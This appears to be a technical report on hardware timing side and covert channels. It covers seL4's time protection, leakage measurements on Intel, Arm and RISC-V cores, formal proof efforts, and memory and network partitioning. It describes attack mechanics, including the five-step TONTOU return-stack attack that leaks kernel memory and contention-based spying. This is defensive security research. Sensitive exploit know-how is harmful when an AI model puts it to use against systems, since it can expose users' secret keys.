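Ge and colleagues estimated each channel's size as mutual information, the average number of bits that a receiver with unlimited computing power can learn from each symbol sent. Random noise makes this estimate slightly positive even when nothing leaks. They therefore shuffled the receiver's measurements at random to break any connection with what was sent, then estimated the information again. They calculated a noise limit from 100 such shuffles and counted an original estimate above that limit as a leak, unless it was below 1 millibit, the resolution of their tool.

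The tests used an Intel Core i7-4770 (Haswell) and an older Arm Cortex-A9. The sender and receiver took turns on one core, and each test targeted one kind of hidden state. The table gives the results in millibits, with the noise limit in brackets.

| Hidden state | Intel, unprotected | Intel, protected | Arm, unprotected | Arm, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
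| First-level instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| Stored address translations | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch targets | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | – | – |

Time protection left one definite channel, through the Intel processor's second-level cache. The channel was 98% smaller, but a sender could still transmit about one bit in every 20 symbols. When the researchers turned off the processor's data prefetcher, the estimated leakage fell to 6.4 millibits per symbol, against a noise limit of 4.1. They concluded that the prefetcher retains information about past accesses that none of their flushing operations erased. They suspected that the remaining leakage came from an instruction prefetcher, which they could not turn off. Flushing every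 cache and disabling the data prefetcher closed the channel, but with much more overhead.

The other results are consistent with closed channels, but some of the noise limits are wide. For branch targets on the Arm machine, the estimate was higher with protection than without, and the test can't show whether anything leaked. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampled data can prove the absence of a leak. They also used simple message encodings, since they wanted to find out whether channels existed rather than how fast a clever sender could make them.

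They also tested an attack between two cores of the Intel processor. The victim repeatedly decrypted a file with the encryption program GnuPG, while the spy watched the large cache that the cores share. Without protection, the spy could see each time the victim squared a number, and the length of the intervals between squarings depended on the bits of the secret key. With the cache divided by colour, the spy detected no activity by the victim.

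The tests left out covert channels between programs running simultaneously on different cores, because no mainstream processor could divide the wires and buses they share. Ge and colleagues also assumed that two domains never run at once on the same core. Their results therefore apply to a system that runs one domain at a time, or to a cloud server where only side channels matter because a malicious program could send its secrets out over the network anyway.

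### What the protection cost

Switching between domains took less than 1 microsecond on the unprotected Intel machine and 30 microseconds with time protection, before padding. On the Arm machine it took up to 1.6 microseconds without protection and 27 to 31 with it. If domains switch every 10 milliseconds, switching with time protection takes about 0.3% of the processor's time. Flushing all the caches instead would take about 3% on the Intel machine and 4% on the Arm machine.

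Most of the Intel figure came from a workaround. The processor had no instruction that flushed only the first-level caches, so the kernel displaced their contents by reading a buffer and running a chain of jumps, nearly all of which the processor mispredicted. Ge and colleagues estimated that proper flush instructions would reduce this part to about 1 microsecond.

To measure the effect on ordinary programs, the researchers ran the Splash-2 benchmarks with half of the cache colours, alternating with an idle domain. With padding, the programs slowed down by an average of 3.4% on the Intel machine and 1.1% on the Arm machine, and by 11.1% and 7.1% in the worst cases. Passing a message between two programs, which microkernels do constantly, took no noticeable extra time on the Intel processor but 13 to 15% more on the Arm one, whose store of address translations performed poorly with several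 kernels. Each additional kernel used roughly 100 KiB of memory per core.

These figures suggest that time protection has an acceptable overhead for systems that can work in fixed turns. However, the benchmarks dated from 1995 and did not measure the overhead of the fixed turns. Heiser and colleagues point out that no other domain can use the time an idle domain leaves free, and that a device may have to wait tens or hundreds of milliseconds for its domain's next turn. They consider this wait too long for most real systems and propose lending idle time to domains that have been proved not to leak.

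### An induction over switches

The reason why flushing, partitioning and padding are enough together can be put as a proof by induction. Let A be the observer and B a domain with a secret, and compare two runs of the machine that differ only in that secret. Divide the hidden state into *F*, which the kernel flushes at every switch, *P*<sub>A</sub>, the part that belongs to A, and *P*<sub>B</sub>, the part that belongs to B. While A is running, the duration of its next instruction is

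*t* = *f*(*F*, *P*<sub>A</sub>, A's own program and data),

where *f* is some fixed function that nobody needs to know. The claim is that A starts each of its turns at the same time, and with the same *F* and *P*<sub>A</sub>, in both runs.

The claim holds for A's first turn if the machine starts in the same state in both runs. Suppose it holds for some turn. A's first instruction in that turn then takes the same time in both runs and has the same effect on the hidden state, so the same is true of the second instruction and every later one. A therefore ends its turn with the same *P*<sub>A</sub> in both runs. B runs next and may behave differently in the two runs, but it can change only *F* and *P*<sub>B</sub>. After B's turn, the kernel resets *F* to its fixed contents and waits until the fixed time, so A's next turn starts at the same time and with the same *F* and *P*<sub>A</sub> in both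 runs. The claim therefore holds for every turn, and A can never learn the secret by timing its own work.

In the 64-set cache example, the spy found the victim's secret because one set took longer to read than the others. If the kernel flushes this cache before the spy's turn, all eight reads in every set go to the slower cache. If the spy's lines are still in its own part of that cache, each set takes 8 × 14 = 112 cycles, whatever the secret was.

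Heiser and colleagues use the same idea to make a formal proof practical. Manufacturers don't publish exact timings, and some instructions can take many times longer in one hidden state than in another, so a proof that had to calculate durations would be impractical. They instead model time as advancing by an unspecified but deterministic function of the hidden state. The proof must show that the kernel always respects the partitions, performs the flush and waits long enough. These are claims about the kernel's behavior, which existing verification methods can handle.

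The induction fails if the duration also depends on other state that B can change and that the kernel neither flushes nor partitions. The Intel prefetcher contained such state. Heiser and colleagues therefore assume that the hardware provides mechanisms for partitioning or flushing, that these mechanisms work, and that together they cover all the state that affects timing. They report that no current processor they had examined fully met these conditions, although their experiments with an open-source processor indicated that the missing flush could be added with little overhead.

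The method also still requires some knowledge of particular mechanisms. The padding depends on the worst-case duration of a flush, and the Intel workaround relied on undocumented rules about which cache line the processor replaces. Proving that the kernels' shared data always takes the same time to access requires reasoning about the cache in some detail, and Heiser and colleagues expected this to be the hardest part of the proof.

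### How far the proof has come

seL4 was a natural candidate for such a proof because it already had machine-checked proofs that its code does what a formal model specifies and that the model keeps domains' data confidential. But as *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), by Buckley, Sison and colleagues, explains, the confidentiality proofs cover only leaks through documented state that the kernel is aware of. They explicitly exclude timing.

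Early expectations differed even within the group. In *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), Heiser, Klein and Murray claimed that they would be able to prove time protection for hardware that met their conditions. In the same year, Ge and colleagues, including Heiser, wrote that such proofs were beyond current methods for any non-trivial system and called the group's ideas for a proof speculative.

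In 2023 Robert Sison and colleagues published a formal definition of time protection for operating-system kernels. The older seL4 proofs could specify only whether one domain may send information to another. Sison (2026) explains in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, his slides for the September 2026 seL4 Summit, that the new definition can also specify which parts of the machine may carry information and when. Buckley and colleagues based their work on a version of seL4 that gives domains turns of fixed length in a fixed order, as the induction requires. They also moved time protection to a RISC-V processor with hardware support for it.

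The remaining task is to show that the kernel itself satisfies the definition. The proofs describe seL4 at three levels: an abstract model, a more detailed executable specification, and the C code. A refinement proof shows that the code does nothing the model doesn't allow, so results about the model also hold for the code. Timing complicates this because reading an address changes a cache, and the abstract model was designed to describe the kernel's results, not every address it reads.

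The first plan, from 2023 and 2024, was to have the model keep a running set of the addresses the kernel accessed on behalf of a domain. The researchers would then prove that this set only ever contained addresses that the security policy gives to the domain. For the result to carry over to the C code, the set would have to include every address the code touches.

The group gave this plan up for two main reasons. First, many existing proofs relied on certain operations changing nothing, and the new record changed more than 125 times in the model. After some repairs, the researchers still counted about 245 broken steps in the proofs of the kernel's basic properties, 94 in those about access control and 346 in those about information flow, or 685 altogether. These steps are arguments that no longer fit the changed model, and they aren't evidence that the kernel leaks. Second, the lower levels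 touch addresses that don't appear in the abstract model, so the inclusion that the plan needed was doubtful and an unknown number of further repairs remained. In *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, a talk from June, Sison (2026) adds that checking each address in the C code had to be made manageable.

The new plan replaces the running record with a fixed set of permitted addresses. The kernel finds its data by following references from one object to another, for example from its record of a program to that program's page table. The researchers want to prove that none of these references points outside the permitted set. If this is true before and after every kernel operation, the kernel can't reach another domain's memory by following them. Reading memory no longer alters the model, so the older proofs can stay largely as they are. At the lower levels, the researchers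 aim to show that the same property ensures every access in the C code passes its check.

As of September 2026, the proof of this property for the abstract model was still in progress. Sison reported that the group had otherwise connected the model to its 2023 proofs of time protection. The refinement to the executable specification and the C code, which continues work from a student's thesis, was still to come. The work covers only domains that may not communicate at all, on 64-bit RISC-V processors. The property is therefore precisely defined and its proof for the model is partly complete, but there is no finished proof that the running kernel prevents timing channels. Even a finished proof would assume that the processor's mechanisms reach all the hidden state that affects timing.

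## Whether all hidden state can be found and erased

Three years before publishing its work on time protection, Heiser's group tested whether an operating system can reach and fully erase a processor's hidden state, and found that it could not on the commercial processors of the time.

### What survived every flush in 2016

In 2016, Ge and colleagues tested three Intel processors (Sandy Bridge, Haswell and Skylake) and three Arm processors (Cortex-A9, A53 and A57). They ran a sender and a receiver in turns on one core, with seL4 and almost no other software, to reduce noise. To send a number through a cache, the sender touched that many cache sets, and the receiver then timed a pass through its own data or code. Similar tests covered the stored address translations and two parts of the branch predictor, one that records where branches lead and one that records whether the program took them.

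The researchers then repeated the tests, using every reset the manufacturers documented each time the programs switched. On the Intel chips they could flush all the caches and address translations and turn off the data prefetcher, but Intel provided no way to reset the branch predictor, while Arm did. Neither company let software flush or disable the instruction prefetcher. The researchers avoided tricks that relied on undocumented behaviour because they may stop working on the next version of a chip.

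As in the 2019 tests, they set noise limits by shuffling and counted a leak only if the estimate exceeded all 1,000 estimates from shuffled data. The table gives the remaining leakage in bits per symbol, with the highest estimate from shuffled data in brackets.

| Processor | First-level data cache | First-level instruction cache | Stored address translations | Branch history | Branch targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
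| Sandy Bridge | 0.038 (0.025) | 0.85 (0.05) | 0.47 (0.29) | 1.0 (0.023) | 1.7 (1.2) |
| Haswell (64-bit) | 0.43 (0.24) | 0.36 (0.1) | 0.18 (0.1) | 1.0 (0.002) | 1.6 (0.5) |
| Skylake | 0.18 (0.01) | 0.18 (0.09) | 0.11 (0.06) | 1.0 (0.002) | 1.9 (1.2) |
| Cortex-A9 | 0.11 (0.046) | 1.0 (0.72) | 0.16 (0.087) | 0.009 (0.008) | 0.068 (0.032) |
| Cortex-A53 | 0.15 (0.079) | 0.5 (0.24) | 0.14 (0.08) | 0.5 (0.02) | 0.15 (0.08) |

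On the Cortex-A57, Ge and colleagues measured only the instruction cache, where flushing reduced the leak from 6 bits to 2.8. Every remaining leak was above its noise limit, some only barely. In one test on the Cortex-A9, flushing only the caches left a leak of at least 0.3 bits per symbol. They calculated that this would amount to 150 bits per second, enough to send a typical RSA key in under half a minute.

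The flushes failed for different reasons. On the Intel chips, the branch history channel carried the full one bit per symbol because nothing erased the history. On Skylake, the receiver's typical times for a 0 and a 1 differed by 10 cycles without any countermeasures and by 20 cycles with all of them. The Cortex-A53 had an instruction for invalidating branch predictions, but the shortest times were still 150 cycles for a 0 and 156 for a 1.

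Flushing only the address translations on Skylake left the address-translation channel almost unchanged, presumably because the processor also keeps translation data in its ordinary data cache. Flushing the caches as well nearly closed the channel.

The researchers never fully explained the leak through the instruction cache. They considered whether Intel's flush might skip this cache, since programs rarely modify their own instructions. To test this, they rewrote the code before each flush so the processor had to discard the old copy. About 0.2 bits still leaked on Haswell and Skylake. They suspected the instruction prefetcher but had no documentation to check.

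Ge and colleagues concluded that no processor they tested was suitable for preventing leaks between programs that take turns on a core. This is strong evidence that the reset operations available at the time were inadequate, but manufacturers might still be able to build better ones.

### What vendors have added since

Intel improved its resets within two years, issuing new controls for branch prediction after Spectre. It delivered them through microcode, low-level code inside a processor that the manufacturer can update after sale. Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2018) tested the controls in *No Security Without Time Protection*. The first version, which Intel withdrew because it caused startup problems, closed most of the remaining channels but left a clear one through Skylake's branch history. The revised version closed every remaining channel they had measured on the chips that supported it, even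 with the data prefetcher on.

However, the system still had to flush all the caches at each switch. On Sandy Bridge, flushing and refilling them took up to 12 milliseconds, longer than the 10-millisecond turns in the later time protection tests. Those tests did not use the full flush, and one channel through the second-level cache remained.

Trujillo and Yan describe many further defences in *TONTOU*. Newer Intel and AMD processors keep predictions learned from ordinary programs separate from those the kernel uses. Some Intel systems also clear the branch history whenever a program enters the kernel, and some AMD systems replace an entry in the predictor just before each return within the kernel. Vendors added several of these defences after researchers had broken earlier ones. Kovacs reported in late September 2026 that the latest Spectre variant targets compilers in browsers and in the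 kernel.

Most of these defences have a narrower purpose than time protection. They are meant to stop a program from steering the kernel's predictions, and they clear or separate only the part of the predictor involved. They don't return the whole core to a fixed state before another domain runs.

### A temporal fence on an open processor

In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues added an instruction called the temporal fence to CVA6, an open-source RISC-V core whose whole design they could inspect and change. The instruction clears hidden state in the core and then waits until a fixed time after the timer interrupt that began the context switch. They divided the second-level cache by colour and tested only a sender and receiver taking turns on the core.

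They built three versions of the fence:

- The basic flush clears the parts that earlier attacks had used, namely the first-level caches, the stored address translations and the branch predictors.
- The extended flush also clears smaller components that the researchers found by studying the design. These include the generators of pseudo-random numbers that choose which cache line to evict, and the arbiters that decide which of several waiting memory requests goes first.
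- The full reset clears everything in the core except the state that the instruction set defines, such as the registers.

The table compares them on a core with a write-through data cache, which immediately passes every write to the next cache. Leakage is in millibits per symbol, with the noise limit in brackets.

| | No protection | Basic flush | Extended flush | Full reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
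| First-level data cache | 1,629 (0.5) | 10.7 (1.6) | 248.4 (10.0) | 21.9 (27.8) |
| First-level instruction cache | 1,891 (0.5) | 9.5 (1.4) | 33.4 (42.0) | 42.0 (42.5) |
| Stored address translations | 378 (0.1) | 1.7 (4.4) | 4.8 (5.7) | 4.3 (7.9) |
| Branch targets | 3,611 (0.1) | 54.8 (134.4) | 84.2 (156.5) | 137.6 (161.7) |
| Branch history | 3,933 (0.4) | 137.4 (160.5) | 161.0 (160.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |
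| Switch time (cycles) | 1,243 | 4,073 | 4,067 | 4,125 |

The basic flush emptied both caches but left small leaks through them, because the state of the number generators and arbiters still depended on what the sender had done.

The extended flush cleared more state but leaked far more through the data cache. Wistoff and colleagues attribute this mainly to reduced noise, since clearing the other components removed disturbances that had been hiding a small channel. They traced the channel by simulating the core. The clear signal reached components at slightly different times, so information could flow from a component that had not yet been cleared into one that had. A memory request issued just before the fence could also remain pending until the flush finished, then leave a trace in the clean state.

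The full reset deals with both problems. It first writes modified data back to memory and waits for outstanding requests to finish. It then clears the cache memories line by line and holds the clear signal for several cycles, long enough for it to reach the whole core. With the full reset, no estimate in the table exceeds its noise limit.

The researchers repeated the tests with a write-back data cache, which keeps modified data until it has to make room. After the full reset, the estimated leakage through the instruction cache was 13.5 millibits, just above the limit of 13.4. By their own criterion this counts as a leak, although they report that the full reset closed every channel. The excess is probably chance, since noise alone should occasionally exceed a 95% limit. But some of the other limits are above 100 millibits, where a real leak of a few tens of millibits could have gone unnoticed.

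The full reset took barely longer than either flush. With the write-back cache, a switch took 22,450 cycles with the full reset and 22,402 with either flush, compared with 1,827 without protection. Writing back a completely modified data cache took up to 18,646 of the cycles in a protected switch, whereas the reset signal took 16. A software-only defence, in which the kernel overwrote the caches with its own data, took about 41,000 cycles and left almost half of the data-cache leak in place.

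Benchmark programs slowed by 0.7% on average with the full reset and a switch every 10 million cycles. Wistoff and colleagues report that the core's area grew by 0.4% in their evaluation and by 0.13% in their introduction. The lower figure matches the fence's control circuit alone. They don't give separate areas for the three versions, so the table can't show how much extra circuitry the full reset needs.

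### Listing what to keep

For the two flushes, the designer has to list everything to erase. If the designer forgets a component, programs still run correctly and the leak may go unnoticed for years. The full reset instead needs a list of what to keep, which on CVA6 consists of the integer and floating-point registers, the control registers and the fence's own controller. If the designer leaves a register off this list, programs lose data and fail, so ordinary testing is likely to reveal the mistake.

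The list of what to keep is also easier to write, because the instruction set already documents most of it. A new predictor or prefetcher requires no change to the list. If designers build it from the same resettable storage cells as the rest of the core, the fence clears it even if nobody has considered whether it leaks.

The designer must still list some state even with a full reset. Large memories such as caches have no reset input, so the designer must find each one and add circuitry to overwrite it. Putting too much on the list of what to keep could also let hidden information through unnoticed, because the program would run correctly either way. The fence covers only the core, so the system must still divide the outer caches and deal with the wires and memory beyond them. Within those limits, a designer can check that the full reset is complete from the chip's source code, without knowing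 about any particular attack.

### From a small core to a large one

CVA6 runs instructions in program order and stores little history. Its branch predictor has room for 16 branch targets, while outside measurements cited by Ge and colleagues suggest about 4,096 on Intel's Ivy Bridge generation. The larger predictor's size alone shouldn't be an obstacle to erasing it, because clearing one entry per cycle would take 4,096 cycles, far fewer than CVA6 needs to write back its data cache.

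Out-of-order execution makes the reset harder. Fast processors start later instructions before earlier ones finish, and many keep final and provisional results together in one large set of physical registers. A separate table records which physical register currently holds the value of each documented register. A full reset must keep the final values and discard the rest, so it can't just preserve a fixed block of storage cells and erase everything else. The table's contents also depend on what ran before, so the reset might have to move each value to a standard position in case the old arrangement affects timing.

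Wistoff and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the state to keep may be harder on an out-of-order core, but they expect it to be feasible with reasonable effort. An August 2023 reply on the seL4 mailing list, apparently by Heiser, mentioned an out-of-order version that confirmed the earlier results but was not yet published. This is encouraging but much weaker evidence than the measurements on CVA6. The principle of clearing everything by default should still apply to out-of-order cores, but the evidence that it closes the channels comes from a small core running at 50 MHz on a programmable chip.

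### TONTOU: poisoning state after cleaning

The leak through CVA6's extended flush arose partly because clean state became dirty again before anyone used it. In August 2026, Trujillo and Yan showed that an attacker can cause this deliberately on commercial processors. TONTOU stands for "time of neutralization to time of use", the interval their attack exploits.

Their main target was an AMD defence for returns, the instructions that take a program back to where it called a function. A processor predicts where each return will go from a small stack of recent return addresses. Before every return, the defence makes the kernel perform a dummy call that puts a harmless address on top of this stack. The real return follows two instructions later, typically after tens of nanoseconds, according to Digital Trends.

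The attacker needs only an ordinary program without special permissions, and the attack works as follows:

1. The program plants false predictions that match addresses in the kernel's code for handling interrupts.
2. It sets a timer and makes a system call. A second thread on the same core pushes the defence's instructions out of the cache, which slows them down and lengthens the interval.
3. The timer goes off after the dummy call but before the return, so the kernel stops to handle the interrupt.
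4. While the interrupt code runs, the false predictions make the processor put an address chosen by the attacker on the return stack.
5. The kernel resumes and reaches the return. The processor predicts that it leads to the attacker's address and transiently runs the kernel code there, which reads a secret and leaves a trace in the cache.

The interval is hard to hit, but the attacker can try many times. In the system call that Trujillo and Yan chose, about 2% of attempts hit it while the processor's registers held values the attacker controlled.

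They tested AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 4 and Intel's Cascade Lake Refresh and Arrow Lake with all default protections on. They built a complete attack only on Zen 2. Running on all eight cores, it read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 92% accuracy. At that rate, reading a 32-byte key takes about six seconds, but the attacker would probably have to read it several times to correct the errors. The attack also has to find where Linux has placed the kernel in memory. This step succeeded in all ten runs and typically took about nine minutes.

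The evidence for the other chips is weaker. On the two Intel processors, interrupts caused wrong predictions in 0.037% and 0.22% of attempts. The researchers had added the vulnerable code to the kernel and lengthened the interval by making the kernel copy 8,192 bytes. A real attack would need suitable code already in the kernel, which the researchers consider realistic based on earlier work. The main test caused no wrong predictions on Zen 4, because the technique for planting addresses there doesn't reach the top of the return stack.

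AMD patched the kernel, whereas Intel said its existing guidance covered attacks of this kind. Trujillo and Yan object that the guidance doesn't mention interrupts and that Linux's default protections don't stop the attack. They didn't test Arm processors but informed Arm, which also uses defences of this type. Arm classed the attack as "passive leakage", which it does not actively protect against. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026), Arm added that the behaviour would not give an attacker direct, deterministic control over predicted branch targets.

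Trujillo and Yan expect that cleaning again after each interrupt would work for AMD's return stack. On older Intel chips, it would probably make the attack more reliable. The defence on those chips resets the record of recent branches, which the processor uses to look up predictions in a separate table, but doesn't erase the table itself. If every interrupt ends with the same branch record, the attacker's training and the victim's branch are more likely to lead to the same table entry. Erasing only part of the state can therefore help an attacker exploit the rest.

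### Whether time protection would stop it

Supporters of time protection can reply that TONTOU defeats partial cleaning on systems that accept interrupts at any moment. In the version Ge and colleagues built, an attacker's timer can't go off during the victim's turn, and the flush at the domain switch removes any false predictions the attacker planted. If the attacker and the victim run in different domains and the flush is complete, steps 1 and 3 of the attack fail.

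But the attack on Zen 2 doesn't need the victim to run. The attacker's program sets a timer and makes a system call, and the kernel runs on its behalf. Flushing at domain switches doesn't stop the attack because no domain switch takes place. The attack can still reveal other users' data because the Linux kernel maps almost all physical memory, including memory that the current program isn't allowed to read.

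The induction over switches has an unstated condition, which is that the kernel must not transiently read B's memory during A's turn. Such a read can make the duration of A's instructions depend on B's secret, but the induction requires that duration to depend only on flushed state, A's own hidden state, and A's own program and data. Giving each domain its own kernel solves this only if the processor can't use that kernel's address mappings to reach another domain's memory, even on a wrong prediction. Colouring the caches doesn't ensure this.

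With that condition, the reply succeeds for systems that can work in fixed turns. In a 2023 message to the seL4 mailing list, Heiser wrote that preventing all flow of information through time "requires strict time partitioning, no if's, no but's". General-purpose systems are far from this. Trujillo and Yan consider it infeasible to block interrupts whenever the kernel runs, because the system would respond too slowly. Trujillo and Yan didn't test a system with time protection, so the reply rests on the argument, not on an experiment.

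### What outsiders cannot check

Anyone who tests a commercial processor from outside has to guess where it might keep state. A test can reveal a leak through a component the tester had in mind, or occasionally through one nearby, but it can't show that the tester has considered every place the processor keeps state.

A protection may work differently on two processors even if it has the same name on both. Earlier research had found that Intel's BHI_DIS_S setting stops the kernel from making any predictions based on branch history. Trujillo and Yan were surprised to cause such predictions on Arrow Lake with the setting on. When they repeated the test on Raptor Lake, an older Intel chip, they found none. They suspect that Intel implemented the setting differently in the two generations, but they can't confirm this without seeing the designs.

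When the extended flush on CVA6 leaked, Wistoff and colleagues could simulate the circuit, follow the information through it and identify the component responsible. After the similar surprise with the instruction cache in 2016, Ge and colleagues could only suspect a prefetcher. Automated inference of hidden designs from timing may improve, but it will still cover only the behaviour that the experiments trigger.

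### A contract for hidden state

Ge and colleagues proposed in 2018 that manufacturers take responsibility for completeness. Their augmented instruction set architecture would add a small set of promises about timing to the existing documentation:

- The operating system can partition or reset every shared hardware feature.
- If several programs can use a feature simultaneously, the system can partition it, and the partitions never change unless the operating system changes them.
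- If the processor finds state only by virtual addresses, which programs choose for themselves, programs can't share it simultaneously and the system can reset it. An operating system can't colour such state, since colouring depends on its choice of physical addresses.
- The manufacturer specifies exactly how to partition or reset each feature, and every reset takes either constant time or no longer than a stated maximum.
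- The manufacturer states whether each reset acts on state derived from data, from instructions, or from the addresses of either.

The promises don't require a manufacturer to publish its designs. It could describe all the caches, predictors and prefetchers that use virtual addresses as a single unit with one reset operation. Ge and colleagues designed the promises this way because they expected companies to protect trade secrets and to want freedom to change their chips. The details could vary between processor versions, and software could query the processor for the values it needs. Within a core, the temporal fence already provides much of what the promises require.

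Under such a contract, operating system developers would no longer depend on researchers to discover each new predictor. A manufacturer that added one would have to make the existing reset clear it or document another reset. Outsiders would still have to trust the manufacturer's promise, but an auditor with access to the design could check it, and a single measured leak could refute it. At present, Intel and Arm can respond to a new channel by pointing to guidance, because their instruction sets have never guaranteed that timing would reveal nothing.

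The contract alone would not have prevented TONTOU. It guarantees that a reset works when the operating system requests one, and AMD's dummy call did put a safe address on the return stack. The operating system must still make sure that nothing an attacker can influence runs between the reset and the moment the processor uses the clean state.

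## Resources that cannot be flushed, and the cost of dividing them

Even a complete reset does not close contention channels, which arise when two programs compete for the same resource at the same moment. These resources include the chip's internal wires, memory controllers, the execution units inside a core and the chip's power supply. To close a contention channel, the system must either give each domain a fixed share of the resource or stop domains from using it at the same time.

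### How competition for memory reveals activity

Main memory consists of banks that can work in parallel. Each bank stores its data in rows and copies one row at a time into a buffer before reading from it. A memory controller receives requests from all the cores and sets their order.

*DAGguise* describes a spy that repeatedly requests data from one row of one memory bank, sending each request a fixed time after the previous one returns. In an illustrative example, a request takes 100 cycles when nobody else uses the memory. If the victim requests data from another bank, the spy's request may take 110 cycles because the two share a queue and wires. If the victim uses the same bank and row, the spy's request has to wait for the victim's to finish and takes 200 cycles. If the victim uses another row of that bank, the controller must also close one row and open another, and the spy's request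 may take 230 cycles. From these delays, the spy learns when the victim used memory and something about which bank and row it used. The spy has to send its requests while the victim is running, whereas with Prime+Probe it can measure after the victim has finished.

Earlier researchers had used this kind of contention to attack RSA keys and monitor keystrokes. Shafiee, Gundu and colleagues, in *Avoiding Information Leakage in the Memory Controller with Fixed Service Policies*, explain that in the RSA attack, the victim's memory traffic depended on the number of 1s in its private key. For a random 1,024-bit number, that count reveals only about 6 bits on average, but it narrows the search for the key. Cooperating programs can send far more, and Shafiee and colleagues cite a covert channel through the memory bus that carried over 100 kilobits per second.

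### Two threads on one core

Many processors run two threads on one core simultaneously, which Intel calls hyperthreading. The threads share the core's execution units. If the victim's thread occupies the multiplier, a multiplication in the spy's thread has to wait, so the spy can tell when the victim multiplies. The threads also share the first-level caches and the predictors, and because both threads run at the same time, the kernel can't flush these between one thread's turn and the other's.

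Wistoff and colleagues explain that designers don't divide the core among programs because a program with only a fixed part of it would usually become unacceptably slow. The core has few of each resource, and designers choose the number so that a single program can make good use of them all.

*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* explains that, to prevent this leakage, the operating system must either disable hyperthreading or give all of a core's threads to the same domain. The second option doesn't reduce throughput when a domain has enough threads to fill its cores. But a domain with a single thread leaves half of its core's thread slots empty, so the core does less work than it would if another program could use them.

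### Fixed slots in a memory controller

In *Timing channel protection for a shared memory controller* (2014), Wang, Ferraiuolo and Suh proposed a controller that removes interference between domains by serving one at a time, in turns of fixed length. According to Shafiee and colleagues, the suggested turn was 96 nanoseconds, but the controller had to stop accepting new requests for about the last 65 so that none ran into the next domain's turn. Giving each domain its own memory banks reduced this period to 12 nanoseconds.

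Shafiee and colleagues' own design, Fixed Service, makes every thread send exactly one request in each fixed-length interval. If a thread has no request waiting, the controller reads a random address for it and discards the result. Every request also opens a row, reads or writes, and closes the row, so a row left open by one request can't speed up the next.

The length of the interval depends on how closely requests can follow each other. In the simulated system, each of eight threads had its own rank, a group of memory chips that work together. A data transfer takes 4 memory cycles and switching ranks takes 2, so transfers must start at least 6 cycles apart. But all the ranks receive their commands over the same wires, which carry one command per cycle. A read's two commands are sent 22 and 11 cycles before its transfer, and a write's are sent 16 and 5 cycles before. Commands can therefore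 collide if two transfers start 5, 6, 11 or 17 cycles apart. If transfers start every *l* cycles, none of these numbers can be a multiple of *l*. This rules out a gap of 6, but 7 works because its multiples are 7, 14, 21 and up. Serving one request from each of the eight threads then takes 8 × 7 = 56 cycles, and the data wires are busy for at most 4 of every 7 cycles, or 57% of the time.

Neither the slots nor the form of the requests depends on what any thread is doing, and Shafiee and colleagues argue mathematically that the schedule leaks nothing. They also ran a benchmark alongside seven threads that never used memory, then alongside seven that used it heavily. The benchmark's progress differed visibly between the two runs with an ordinary controller but was identical with Fixed Service.

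The loss of throughput depends on how far the system can divide the memory itself. The table gives throughput as a share of an ordinary, leaky controller's in the same simulations.

| Division of memory | Fixed Service | Best design with turns |
|---|---|---|
| Each thread has its own rank | 73% | – |
| Each thread has its own banks | 48% | 43% |
| Threads share all banks | 40% | 20% |

In the best case, the protection reduces throughput by 27%. Dummies made up 36% of all memory requests on average, ranging from 2.3% for one program to 87% for another. Using the empty slots to fetch data that a thread would probably need soon improved performance by 11%. The dummies also keep the memory's power use constant. Skipping them, together with two other energy-saving measures, cut memory energy by 52.5%, but someone who could measure power might then be able to tell busy threads from idle ones.

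The guarantee covers the schedule, but Shafiee and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit implementing it incorrectly could still leak. They recommend checking the circuit at the level of logic gates.

### Fixed slots on a chip's network

Large chips connect their cores through a network of small routers, often laid out as a grid. *SurfNoC* (Wassel, Gao and colleagues, 2013) describes a network designed so that one domain's traffic can't affect when another domain's packets arrive.

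The obvious schedule lets the whole network carry only one domain's packets in each cycle. With *D* domains, a packet can wait up to *D* − 1 cycles at each router, or *H*(*D* − 1) cycles over *H* routers. SurfNoC staggers the schedule from one router to the next, so that a domain's turn on the next link begins just as its packet is ready to leave the router. The packet waits only when it enters or leaves the network or changes direction. On a two-dimensional grid, this adds at most 3(*D* − 1) cycles, whatever the distance. For 16 domains and a path of 10 routers, the limits are 150 cycles for the obvious schedule and 45 for SurfNoC. In simulations of a 64-node network with 16 domains, the average added delay fell from 66 cycles to 19.

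Each router also keeps separate buffers for each domain, and its internal switch grows roughly in proportion to the number of domains. Wassel and colleagues analysed the flow of information through the router's logic gates to confirm that domains don't interfere. This is stronger evidence than Shafiee and colleagues have for their controller, because it covers a circuit and not just a schedule.

When all domains had traffic to send, total throughput was 4.9% lower with two domains and 20.5% lower with 16 than in an unprotected network with the same buffers and switches. When only one domain was active, it could reach almost half of the normal peak in a network divided between two domains, and about a sixteenth in one divided between 16.

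### Two domains, one of them idle

Suppose a memory controller can serve 100 requests per microsecond and alternates slots between domains A and B, so each gets 50 slots per microsecond. A has a job of 8,000 requests and could send 80 per microsecond, while B is idle. A's job would take 100 microseconds without the fixed slots, but it takes 160 with them because A can send only 50 requests per microsecond. The controller fills B's slots with dummy requests, although A could have used 30 of every 50.

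An ordinary controller would give B's unused slots to A. Suppose B sends 30 requests in a microsecond and A always has more waiting. A gets the other 70 slots, so its count of completed requests shows that B sent 30. If B can send anything from 0 to 50 requests, there are 51 possible counts, and A can receive up to log₂ 51, or about 5.7, bits per microsecond.

No scheduler can give A the slots that B leaves free and also hide from A that B is idle. Getting those slots changes the service A receives, and A can detect that change.

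### Partitions that follow demand

A compromise is to change the shares only occasionally. Suppose the controller reviews demand once a second and gives A either 50% or 75% of the slots. Most of the waste disappears if B stays idle for long periods. But A can measure its share, so B can still send it one bit per second by being busy or idle before each review, and could pass on a 256-bit key in a little over four minutes. More generally, a system that chooses among *k* divisions *r* times per second leaks at most *r* log₂ *k* bits per second through those choices. Reviewing demand less often reduces this leakage but leaves more hardware idle.

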